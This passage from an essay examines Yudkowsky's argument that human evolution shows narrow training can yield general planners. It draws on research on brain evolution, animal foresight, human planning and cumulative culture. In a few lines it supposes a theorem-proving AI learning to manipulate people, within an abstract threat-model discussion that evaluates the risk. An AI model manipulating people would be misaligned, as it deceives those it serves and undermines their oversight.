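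Children produce new phrases of this kind by mistake, which Pinker offers as evidence that speakers aren't just repeating old idioms without thinking about space. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which she is unlikely to have heard from her parents. Pinker also cites experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. This is fairly good evidence that the mind connects these subjects, but it doesn't establish that this connection lets people prove theorems.

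Pinker also suggests that the ability to reuse concepts evolved because it let people reason about subjects beyond those their mental models first evolved for. If so, selection directly favored some generality, even though it never favored the ability to do physics.

### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two things that people call intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is good design for solving a fixed set of problems. For example, a desert ant can wander far in search of food and return to its nest in a straight line, but it cannot apply the method to anything else. Improvisational intelligence also uses facts that are new, temporary or true only locally.

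They compare a bison with a hunter of the !Kung San, a people of southern Africa. The bison finds grass with abilities that all bison share. The hunter uses arrows tipped with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Most humans have never lived near this beetle, and many have never used arrows, so selection cannot have built an instinct for the technique. The hunter's brain must treat the larva, the arrow and the antelope as examples of broader classes, such as living things, projectiles and prey, and combine them into a method that works locally.

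This leads Cosmides and Tooby to an argument that resembles Yudkowsky's. Someone who improvises has to pursue intermediate goals that have no value in themselves. The fictional swordsman Zorro, for example, plays the fool to hide his identity. Almost anything might be a useful intermediate goal in some situation, so a mind that can improvise will, as a by-product, be able to pursue many arbitrary goals, including ones that do nothing for reproduction. A mind that evolved to work towards getting a beetle larva may also be able to work towards finding a counterexample. This mechanism is more definite than Wright's.

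Cosmides and Tooby's account also makes it less likely that general planning appears whenever tasks are hard. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans, so a general search with no special knowledge soon has too many to check. Local knowledge also causes mistakes when people apply it too widely, as when someone learns that the mushrooms here are edible and eats similar ones three miles away that aren't. Cosmides and Tooby think humans cope by combining many dedicated abilities, which narrow the search, and by keeping track of where each piece of information holds. They admit that nobody has a full account of how this evolved.

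If improvisation takes so many resources, it probably did not arise as a side effect of simple skills. Selection must have favored improvisation itself, presumably because it helped people get food or deal with one another. Only its use in fields such as mathematics would then be a by-product.

### What made hominin brains grow?

Other researchers have studied brain size to find the selection pressures behind human intelligence. Brain size tripled over about four million years in the hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. According to the social brain hypothesis, the difficulty of social life was the main selection pressure on primates. Several studies supported this hypothesis by finding that primates in larger groups tend to have larger brains.

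*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used data on more than 140 species, while earlier studies had used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. After allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, the study found that diet predicted brain size and several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. One explanation is that fruit is harder to find than leaves. But large brains could also have led to the fruit diet, because an animal that has evolved a large brain for some other reason needs richer food.

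Later studies did not settle the matter. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found the most consistent links with ecology, particularly diet, but also some support for social pressures. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) supports both explanations. The answer may also depend on the part of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* tested 11 social and ecological variables and found that species that travel further each day had larger brains overall. Population density, a rough measure of social difficulty, mattered about as much as distance travelled for the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, but had no significant effect on a second region that also helps to control behaviour. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, describe inconsistent results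 as the rule in this field.

In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a simulation of brain evolution in which females divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A larger brain uses more energy but can hold more skill, which helps a female obtain energy. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains the model and its later versions. Each female faces a mix of four challenges: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. The researchers searched for the mix that best reproduced each species' adult brain and body sizes. For *Homo sapiens* it was 60% getting food alone, 30% getting it with a partner and 10% competition between pairs, with no competition between individuals.

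In the model, cooperation made brains smaller because a female could rely on her partner's skill. Competition between individuals led to arms races, but brain tissue needs so much energy that these races didn't produce stable, human-sized brains. For large brains to evolve, skilled individuals also had to be able to keep benefiting from further learning, perhaps because their group had accumulated knowledge for them to learn.

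These percentages come from fitting the model, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on how early humans spent their time that could be used to check them. The model also represents skill as a single quantity, so a female who knew one technique extremely well could have the same score as one who could improvise a hundred. The model may therefore help to explain why brains grew, but it cannot show whether the tasks were narrow.

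A newer version has a result that looks like strong support for Wright's idea of incidental powers. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, recovered the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for brain size or skill. In the run that led to *Homo sapiens*, adult brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Selection acted directly only on the number of ovarian follicles ready to release an egg. In simplified notation, the rate at which brain size at a given age evolves is

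ι × (L₁s₁ + L₂s₂ + … + Lₙsₙ)

Here ι is the supply of mutations, and each s is the strength of selection for more follicles at one age. Each L measures how much inherited changes in brain size and in follicle number at that age vary together. If every L were zero, brain size would not evolve. In the model, hard foraging and continued learning made the important L values positive, so larger brains evolved along with more follicles later in life.

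"By-product" has a technical meaning here. The model assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles, so nothing but follicles could have been under direct selection, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. In a similar model of cats, sharp hearing would be a by-product even if it helped them catch the mice that fed their kittens. Skill in the model still provides the energy a female uses to grow her reproductive tissue, so the result doesn't show that intelligence went beyond what foraging rewarded.

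### Planning a handaxe

Yudkowsky's usual example of an ancestral task is chipping handaxes, which sounds narrow. A toolmaker strikes flakes from both sides of a stone until it has a long cutting edge. Every blow changes the angles available for the next one, and a bad blow can ruin the piece.

For *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking* (2015), Dietrich Stout and colleagues taught modern volunteers to make handaxes and the simpler, older Oldowan tools. They then scanned the volunteers' brains while showing them half-finished tools with a proposed next blow. The volunteers predicted what the blow would do or judged whether it was sensible. Those who judged the moves better were also more successful at making handaxes, but not at making Oldowan tools. The task engaged part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people hold information in mind and work with it.

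Planning helps a modern person make a handaxe, but *Homo erectus* may have done it differently. Raymond Corbey and colleagues, in *The Acheulean handaxe* (2016), propose that the form was at least partly under genetic control, more like a bird's song than a tune people learn from each other. Handaxes stayed remarkably similar for over a million years across several continents, whereas one might expect copying alone to produce more drift. Most archaeologists still think toolmakers learned the form from others.

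Making handaxes is not a good example of a simple task that produced general planning. If the makers planned each blow, the task already rewarded planning. If they followed a largely inherited pattern, as a spider does when it builds a web, general planning must have come from something else.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who call our ancestors' training narrow may mean that the measure of success was narrow, that the range of tasks was narrow or that the environment was. One of these can be narrow while another is broad. For example, a migrating bird that steers by the stars solves one navigation problem across many environments, while a person who never leaves one village may have to build a roof, treat a fever and settle a quarrel.

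| | Score | Range of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our ancestors | reproduction | food, tools, children, rivals and allies | many habitats, full of other people |
| A program that learns Go by playing itself | winning | one game | one board with fixed rules |
| A language model in pre-training | predicting the next token | whatever people write about | text |
| A language model trained further on code and mathematics | passing automatic checks | several kinds of technical problem | software tools |

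All four have a narrow score, but the Go program did not become a general planner. So a narrow score explains little about generality, even though AI training usually shares this feature with natural selection. Yudkowsky's phrase "on the same savannah" is about the environment, and it doesn't describe our ancestors well, because hominins had been living in both Africa and Asia for well over a million years by the time *Homo sapiens* appeared.

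The range of training tasks matters most for transfer, and it varies enormously among AI systems. Pre-training covers more subjects than any forager ever met, while a Go program is trained only on Go. Anyone who draws conclusions about AI training from our ancestors therefore has to specify which kind of training they mean.

The name of an activity can also be a poor guide to the range of tasks it covers. In foraging, the armadillo hunt alone involved tracking, fire, sound, measurement and teamwork. The range depends on how many different problems a single method would have to solve.

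### A dilemma for the argument

If foraging already rewarded improvised planning, then selection trained our ancestors to plan in many different situations, and they became good at it. This resembles an AI that learns to plan because its developers train it on many tasks that require planning, so human evolution would be little evidence about the effects of narrow training. But if foraging rewarded only routines and simple skills, then general planning was a by-product of tasks that did not require it, and human evolution would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion.

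The evidence fits the first possibility better, although much of it comes from living people. The !Kung hunter and the Yanomamö both use methods that are hard to explain as instincts, and the drawbacks that Cosmides and Tooby describe make it unlikely that improvisation evolved merely as a byproduct. But much of the second possibility still holds. No forager gained fitness by proving theorems, and hunting armadillos in their burrows is very different from building rocket engines. Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weaker form: our ancestors' tasks were varied and often required improvisation, but they didn't include most of the fields in which people now excel.

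The tasks may also have been narrower at the start. Pinker thinks our ancestors partly built the cognitive niche themselves, because each gain in know-how, cooperation or language changed their surroundings and made further gains more useful. Early hominins might have faced a fairly limited set of problems, which grew as they began to exploit new foods and deal with cleverer neighbours. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related point about changes in what selection rewarded.) In that case, a little generality may have come first as a by-product, and selection may then have favoured more of it. We have no record of the early steps that would show whether this happened.

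The weaker premise does little harm to the argument when it concerns an AI trained on thousands of different tasks. Such an AI has varied training, as our ancestors did, and may well become a general planner. But the weaker premise does undermine claims about specialised systems, such as Ngo's AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky could reply, plausibly, that hard mathematics is varied too, since a mathematician has to set intermediate goals, abandon failed approaches and combine old ideas in new ways. However, our ancestors learned to improvise with stones, animals and other people, and their descendants later applied that ability to abstract subjects. A theorem-prover that learned to manipulate people would have to transfer its ability in the opposite direction, and human evolution offers no example of that.

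## How general is human planning?

The argument's second premise is that selection made humans general planners. To test this, we can ask what one person can do that a chimpanzee or a raven can't, and whether that person uses the same ability to make stone tools as to prove theorems. The Moon landing is less informative, because thousands of people planned it together, using knowledge that others had written down long before.

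### Apes that save tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would prepare for a later visit. They first trained five animals of each species to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus, as Scientific American reported. Then they blocked the apparatus and offered each ape a choice of suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape went to a waiting room, and the researchers removed every tool it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in and unblocked the apparatus.

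An ape could get the fruit only if it had picked the right tool, carried it out and brought it back. The apes did this more often than chance, even after a 14-hour delay. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, one orangutan came back with the wrong tool and shaped it into one that worked.

Mulcahy and Call also tested whether the apes carried the tool simply because they associated it with food. In this version, an ape that brought the tool back received food without having to use it. Two of the four apes never brought the tool, and the other two seldom did. If the association explained the earlier results, one might expect the apes to have done as well here. But they may not have understood that bringing the tool got them food, so their failure is hard to interpret.

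### Ravens, stones and bottle caps

Apes might share human foresight because they share recent ancestors with us. That couldn't explain foresight in ravens, whose last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Other members of the crow family had already passed some tests of planning, but those tests involved hiding food, which these birds do in the wild and may have a specialised instinct for. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on two tasks that they don't face in nature.

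In the first task, a stone of the right size opened a box of food. Each raven had five trials to learn this, and could then find out that some other objects didn't work. The next day it saw the box of food but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, it could take one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The box came back 15 minutes later. In the second task, a bird practised swapping a bottle cap for food 35 times, and later had to choose the cap before a person willing to trade appeared. Four of the five ravens took part in each task.

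| Test | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | chosen and used in 79% of trials | chosen 143 times out of 144; 78% of these exchanged |
| 17-hour delay | chosen and used in 89% | chosen and exchanged in 96% |
| 15-minute delay, with a smaller food reward on the tray | chosen in 74% | chosen in 73% |
| The same tray, but no delay | chosen in 100% | chosen in 100% |

When the tray held the small reward but no stone or cap, the ravens always took the food. (One female dropped out of the later stone tests because she had invented a way to open the box without a stone.)

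Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize each raven's first trial, before it could have learned from the test itself. The ravens chose the useful object in all eight first trials across the two tasks. Random picks among four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts. But the ravens had already learned that the stone and the cap led to food, so their choices might reflect that earlier learning rather than planning.

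### A learner without foresight

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a learner that cannot imagine the future at all. It stores a value for each thing it sees, and changes that value according to what it sees next:

change in w(S) = α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S))

S is the thing in front of the animal, and S′ is what comes after it acts. The inborn value u is high for food and zero for a stone. The learned value is w, and α sets the speed of learning. A second rule of the same form gives a value to each action, and the animal usually takes the one with the highest value.

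In the simulations α was 0.2 and the food was worth 6. Suppose the stone and the box both start with a learned value of zero. The first time the stone opens the box, the box's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the learner picks up the stone and then sees the box, the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Each further success brings the stone's value closer to the food's. Ignoring the small penalty Lind attached to acting, the stone is worth about 3 after eight successes, and a bottle cap is worth nearly 6 after 35. The small piece of food on the tray was worth only 2, so the learner tends to leave it and take the stone, which looks like self-control.

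With 500 simulated animals per test, the model reproduced the main patterns. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, partly because they had more training. Their performance fell when the tray held food and was nearly perfect without the delay. However, the real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. A simpler learner that valued an action only if food came immediately afterwards failed completely and learned to take the small reward.

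So an animal could succeed in either experiment without imagining the future, although Lind did not show that apes and ravens don't imagine it. He cites programs that beat people at Go as evidence that this kind of learning is powerful, but those programs also search ahead through possible moves, which weakens the comparison.

Better tests prevent the animal from learning during the test, or make a fixed preference for one object useless. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues showed crows an apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose correctly, and because the right tool depended on which apparatus they had seen, a crow that merely liked one tool would have failed half of the tests.

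The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues did something similar with rats. They taught hungry rats that a bar produced dry pellets and a lever produced sugar water, and then made the rats thirsty instead. The rats switched to the lever, but only if they had already learned that sugar water was better for thirst. They seem to have combined two facts, as the cat would if it saw someone plug the mouse's gap and went straight to the fridge. The philosopher David Papineau suggests in *The Evolution of Knowledge* that the rats may simply have acquired a taste for sugar water when thirsty. Even so, he finds it remarkable that the thirsty rats pressed the lever, because pressing it had never relieved their thirst before.

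### Two exits

Most of these experiments test whether an animal can prepare for one future that it has already experienced. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested preparation for two possible futures. They dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it could fall out of either exit. Anyone who realises this should hold a hand under each exit.

Most of the older children covered both exits, while two-year-olds and apes usually covered only one. Four-year-olds covered both immediately and consistently. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) combined the results of their three primate studies in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* Five of the 14 animals (three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey) covered both exits at some point without training, but all five later went back to covering one.

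Those five could clearly make the movement, but they might still have found it awkward, or the apes might not have understood the tube. Seed and Dickerson note in *Future thinking* that young children and chimpanzees also make mistakes when food falls through a bent tube with only one exit. Lambert and Osvath tested the first possibility in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) by dropping two rewards at once into two parallel tubes. Chimpanzees covered both exits in 24% of these trials, but in only 3% when a single reward could fall from either tube. The movement was therefore hard for them, but uncertainty made them much less likely to cover both exits.

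In 2023, another group, led by Jan Engelmann, used a different apparatus. Food sat on two platforms that a stone falling from a tube could tip, and a chimpanzee could hold one or both steady. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 72% of trials when the tube had two exits and the stone could hit either platform, compared with 49% when it could hit only one. Redshaw and Suddendorf object that chimpanzees often grab both platforms without needing to, as they did in that 49% of trials. The tube's second exit may also have drawn the animals' attention to the second piece of food.

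The evidence on chimpanzees remains unsettled. In a more recent tube experiment, over half the chimpanzees covered both exits on their own. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) tested 12 elephants, which had to cover both exits with a single trunk. Eight managed it at least once, but only a female called Nammei did it regularly, in 89 of the 299 trials she did alone.

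Other animals therefore have some of what planning requires. They can act for a reward that is hours away, and some may weigh two possibilities. They can also work through several steps. *Why might animals remember?* reports that crows have used one tool to get another in sequences of three steps, and great apes in sequences of up to five. No experiment has shown an animal making plans about anything as different from its ordinary life as algebra is from foraging. People may differ from other animals mainly in the range of things they can plan about.

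### How far ahead people look

People are not especially thorough planners. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave young adults and children a problem that required two tools, modelled on one that wild chimpanzees had faced. The adults solved it, but like the children, they struggled to select both tools before starting. Researchers might have judged an ape that did the same to be a poor planner.

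Board games allow more exact measurement. In a 2023 study, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a version of four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns putting a piece on any empty square, and the first to line up four wins. The first three moves can be played in 36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840 ways, too many for anyone to check.

The researchers wrote a computer model of a player. It gives each position a rough score, based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, and looks further ahead along the lines of play that seem most promising. It drops moves that look bad and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers adjusted the model until it predicted each person's moves as well as possible. As people gained experience, they looked further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns.

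"Depth" in this study means roughly how many moves, counting the opponent's, the fitted model looks ahead along the best line it finds. The researchers inferred it from people's choices because planning can't be observed directly. A depth of five does not mean that the player considered all 45 million five-move openings. Depth also depends on what counts as a step. Someone who plans to fly to Rome, hire a car and visit an aunt has looked three steps ahead if a step is an errand, but many thousands if a step is a muscle movement. A small depth in a board game therefore doesn't show that people can plan only a short time into the future.

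People can plan further ahead by setting intermediate goals. Voelter and Call (2014) distinguish forward search, in which a planner considers only the current move, from subgoaling, in which the planner fixes a sequence of subgoals before taking the first step. If there are ten possible actions at each step, there are a billion possible nine-step plans. A planner who already knows two good subgoals, one after every three steps, can instead make three separate searches of 1,000 possibilities each, or 3,000 in all. Most of the difficulty then lies in knowing the right subgoals, which usually takes experience in the field.

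People also ignore unpleasant options when they plan. Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) had volunteers move between six boxes, with two possible moves from each, and win or lose money at every move. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. Volunteers tended to stop thinking about a sequence once it reached a large loss, even when later gains would have more than made up for it. This saves effort but can make people miss the best plan.

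How much effort people put into planning depends partly on what is at stake. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found in 2017 that people relied more on planning, and less on habit, in rounds of a game where the rewards were five times as large. Planning did earn more in this game. People seem to save planning, which takes effort, for occasions that justify it.

### One ability or many?

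A person who plans in many fields might have one general ability or a large collection of special ones. On the modular view, the mind consists mainly of specialised mechanisms, or modules, that each work quickly and automatically on one kind of problem. Face recognition is a plausible example. Cosmides and Tooby argue for this view on the grounds that general mechanisms achieve their generality "only at the price of broad ineptitude" (quoted in Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003, *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*).

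An all-purpose problem-solver with no built-in interests also has no way to tell which of countless possible problems to work on. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that drives such as hunger can determine which problem to solve without determining how to solve it. A hungry child can cry for its mother, copy someone who has found food, or work out a plan. In their account, modules supply information, which working memory holds in mind, manipulates and combines to solve problems that our ancestors did not face often enough for a module to evolve.

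They support this with an experiment by the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens suddenly solved the problem by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. This sequence was new, though each movement in it may be innate.

Papineau makes the difference between modules and planning more precise. He imagines an animal that shakes trees when it wants fruit and throws things when a bear comes near. If a bear appears when there is nothing to throw, the animal cannot work out that it could shake a tree to get something. It has both pieces of knowledge in the sense that its habits depend on them, but it cannot combine them. He reserves the term "means-end reasoning" for a system that can combine such facts and act on the result. He thinks that humans have this system alongside older habits and modules, and that these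 still produce most of what people do.

This would explain why people can reason well and still have bad instincts. Papineau gives the example of a medical test for a cancer that 1% of people have. The test detects every case but gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the 10 with the cancer test positive, along with 99 healthy people, so the chance of having the cancer after a positive test is 10 in 109, or about 9%. Many people think that a positive result means they probably have the cancer, and that answer can still feel right after they have done the sum, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

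Even deliberate planning depends on several abilities, and it is possible to have some without the others. Ngo suggested in his dialogue with Yudkowsky that an AI might reason very well for hours and still lose track of a project over a month, because long-term memory is a separate skill. Something similar happened to Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, although his intelligence stayed normal. He could solve a puzzle in front of him but could not have managed a project as long as building a bridge. His case supports Ngo on the narrow point that good reasoning does not guarantee the ability to carry out long plans.

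### Old circuits, new uses

Reading shows how the brain can take on a task it did not evolve for. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently, so there has been no time for a brain area to evolve for reading. Yet readers of very different scripts use roughly the same patch on the underside of the left hemisphere. In people who can't read, this area responds to things such as faces and objects. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call this "neuronal recycling", in which a new skill takes over circuits whose original function is similar enough. They explain arithmetic the same way, as a new use of circuits that humans and monkeys both have for representing approximate quantities.

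In 2016, Marie Amalric and Dehaene looked for the brain circuits behind advanced mathematics. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields as they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about mathematics, including topology and algebra, and others were about general knowledge. In the mathematicians, the mathematical statements activated a network of areas towards the back, side and front of the brain. This network was largely outside the classic language areas and overlapped with the areas that both groups used for simple numbers. So advanced mathematics does seem to build on older, more basic circuits.

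Yudkowsky claims that people prove theorems with the reasoning they use to chip handaxes, but this evidence falls well short of showing that. Toolmaking and mathematics both engage parts of the prefrontal cortex, but so do many other demanding tasks. The smallest spot that such a scan can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use different neurons within it. The mathematicians were also judging statements rather than searching for proofs. Yudkowsky's better evidence is that mathematicians look for smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, which is planning with subgoals. Toolmaking and mathematics may share that method and still depend on very different knowledge.

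Recycling also takes practice. Children need years of teaching to read well, and learning to read doesn't teach them arithmetic. If human generality works like this, it is partly an ability to learn new specialised skills.

### Knowledge as a by-product

Papineau offers a more detailed account of how planning about food and people could lead to science. It relies on two older abilities. One is understanding minds, which lets a person see that Sally thinks the sweets are in one place when they are in another. Anyone who can see this can also want to avoid Sally's mistake. The other is means-end reasoning, which lets people treat a true belief as one more thing to obtain, like fruit, and look for ways to get it, such as checking the drawer, asking a witness or doing the sum on paper. In this account, nothing further has to evolve for people to start investigating the world, so science begins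 as a by-product of these two abilities.

Papineau doesn't think means-end reasoning can be purely a by-product of something else, such as language. A conclusion is useless unless it can change behavior, and before planning evolved, only genes and conditioning could do that. So selection must have built at least the connection that lets a decision override them. He also suspects that selection later gave people some desire for truth for its own sake, since few of our ancestors would have worked out how useful true beliefs are. This makes the second premise more plausible in one respect, because the step from practical planning to abstract inquiry looks small. But Papineau is arguing about what would be sufficient, and he has little direct evidence that it happened this way.

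### Fragments of a planner

In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how such patchy planners as humans could have achieved so much. Ngo asked for the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans. Yudkowsky replied that people contain "fragments of consequentialism", which together imperfectly resemble the full version, and that what people do works only to the extent of that resemblance. He argued that because a person can get food in very different environments, something inside them must be finding the movements that lead to food.

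He compared this with the Carnot engine, the idealized engine in physics textbooks. No real engine matches it, but an inventor can't escape the laws of thermodynamics by building something messier. He also asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A rulebook for finding food anywhere would need a separate rule for every situation, whereas a hunter-gatherer can look around and work out what to do.

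The same evidence can also support a more deflating view, that habit, short searches and long experience explain most human success. Chess masters can rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that their advantage over weaker players almost disappears when the pieces are placed at random, so what the masters have learned is largely specific to chess.

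Yudkowsky's food example doesn't settle which of the two views is right, because rats also find food in many environments, and Lind's simulated animals reach their reward without predicting anything. Both carry out outcome-directed search in the broad sense that includes habit. We can see general planning when people succeed in an unfamiliar situation before they could have learned from reward there. Papineau asks how else anyone could know in advance that a particular rocket would reach the Moon. Trial and error contributed, since engineers learned a great deal from rockets that blew up. But Apollo 11 landed a crew on the Moon on the first attempt.

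The second premise therefore holds if "general" refers to the range of subjects people can plan about, but not if it means that people search deeply and consistently in every field. Yudkowsky needs only the first meaning. If short searches and well-chosen subgoals were enough for spaceflight, an AI wouldn't need to be a perfect planner to be dangerous. But choosing good subgoals depends heavily on knowing the field. An AI that had learned only mathematics might have the method for planning in the outside world but lack the knowledge to use it well.

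## How much of human generality comes from culture?

People get most of the knowledge they plan with from one another. Perhaps natural selection mainly made our ancestors good at learning from other people, and the rest of our generality came from knowledge that built up over thousands of generations. If so, the Moon landing is poor evidence about what happens when a single learner trains on a few hard tasks.

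Researchers call this build-up cumulative culture. A review of experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), describes it as people preserving, recombining and adding to improvements over generations until they have technologies that no individual could have created alone.

### Explorers who starved

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people may be cleverer than other animals, but argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. They attribute foragers' success largely to inherited tools and local knowledge, whereas Pinker attributes it largely to reasoning.

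In *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd gives the example of Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller who set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. To live there, a family has to know how to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, make a harpoon that stays in the seal, and sew clothes that keep out the cold.

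Something similar happened to Robert Burke and William Wills in Australia in 1861, when they ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek. The Yandruwandha people there ate a fern called nardoo, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but they prepared it in ways that made it much safer. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it and wasted away. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

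These men had a year or two at most, often while ill, to work out what local people had learned over centuries. Their deaths show that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge in the short run, but it must still have taken intelligence to invent the first harpoon.

Reasoning for oneself can even do harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious illness over the years. A cook who notices that the manioc tastes fine after half the work and skips the rest may slowly poison her family. Her planning is sound given her model of the world, but that model lacks a fact she has no way to observe.

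Groups can also lose knowledge and fail to recover it on their own. Henrich describes an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people among the Inuit of north-western Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, even though their brains had not changed and some of them must have remembered what a kayak looked like. They went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and taught them the skills again.

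### Improving a wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve even if nobody comes to understand it better. They asked French students to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that the students could set at any of twelve positions. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin. An unbalanced wheel also gets a better start if its centre of mass begins high up.

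The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try | 123.6 metres per hour (about 29 seconds for the track) | 145.7 metres per hour (about 25 seconds) |
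| Correct predictions out of ten | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains made most of the possible improvement. Their predictions stayed only a little better than guessing, which would get about 3.3 right because "no difference" was also an allowed answer.

In another 14 chains, each person could also pass on a short written theory. This did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that mentioned both factors, and 18 got one that mentioned neither. Those whose theory mentioned only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried only one kind of wheel.

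The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin objected, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that learners "do not tinker at random". The experiment supports his objection, since four weights with twelve positions each allow 12⁴ = 20,736 settings and a whole chain made only 25 tries. Many settings are probably about equally good, but the students must have had some useful intuitions about where to put the weights.

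*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again, but this time people's written theories also improved, by about 0.4 points per person on a four-point scale over the first four people in a chain. Better theories went with faster wheels, while scores on the ten-pair test were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels but were then tested on comparing them. An earlier repeat in Lyon had also found that people who worked on the wheel came to understand it better, even with nobody to copy.

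The Lille students probably understood more than their scores suggested. The wheel is also easy to improve without understanding it, because each try takes half a minute and immediately shows whether a change helped. Understanding matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) borrows Plato's example of a traveller who knows which road leads to Larissa. A traveller who also knows why it leads there is better off, presumably because he can find another way if a flood closes it. Inherited technique can therefore replace planning on familiar tasks, but people still have to plan when their usual materials run out or they need to use an old tool for a new purpose.

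### Toddlers and apes

If selection had first made humans better at reasoning about the physical world, we might expect even small children to do it better than apes. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about physical things, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing amounts and choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze, copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

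On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes 33% to 36%. In one social task, the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The children followed her example, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) notes that a later study found much the same pattern in bonobos.

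The result fits the idea that the human advantage begins with learning from others, and that children then use this ability to acquire everything else, including skills with physical things. But the partners in the social tasks were human, which may have helped the children. Two-year-olds also plan poorly, as the tube with two exits showed, and a human advantage in planning might appear later, as the brain matures. The experiment cannot separate the effects of learning from those of maturation in older children.

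Social learning and individual problem-solving may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos, where both live under similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable, so they have had more chances to learn from each other. If selection for social learning also improves individual problem-solving, culture could have helped cause general planning.

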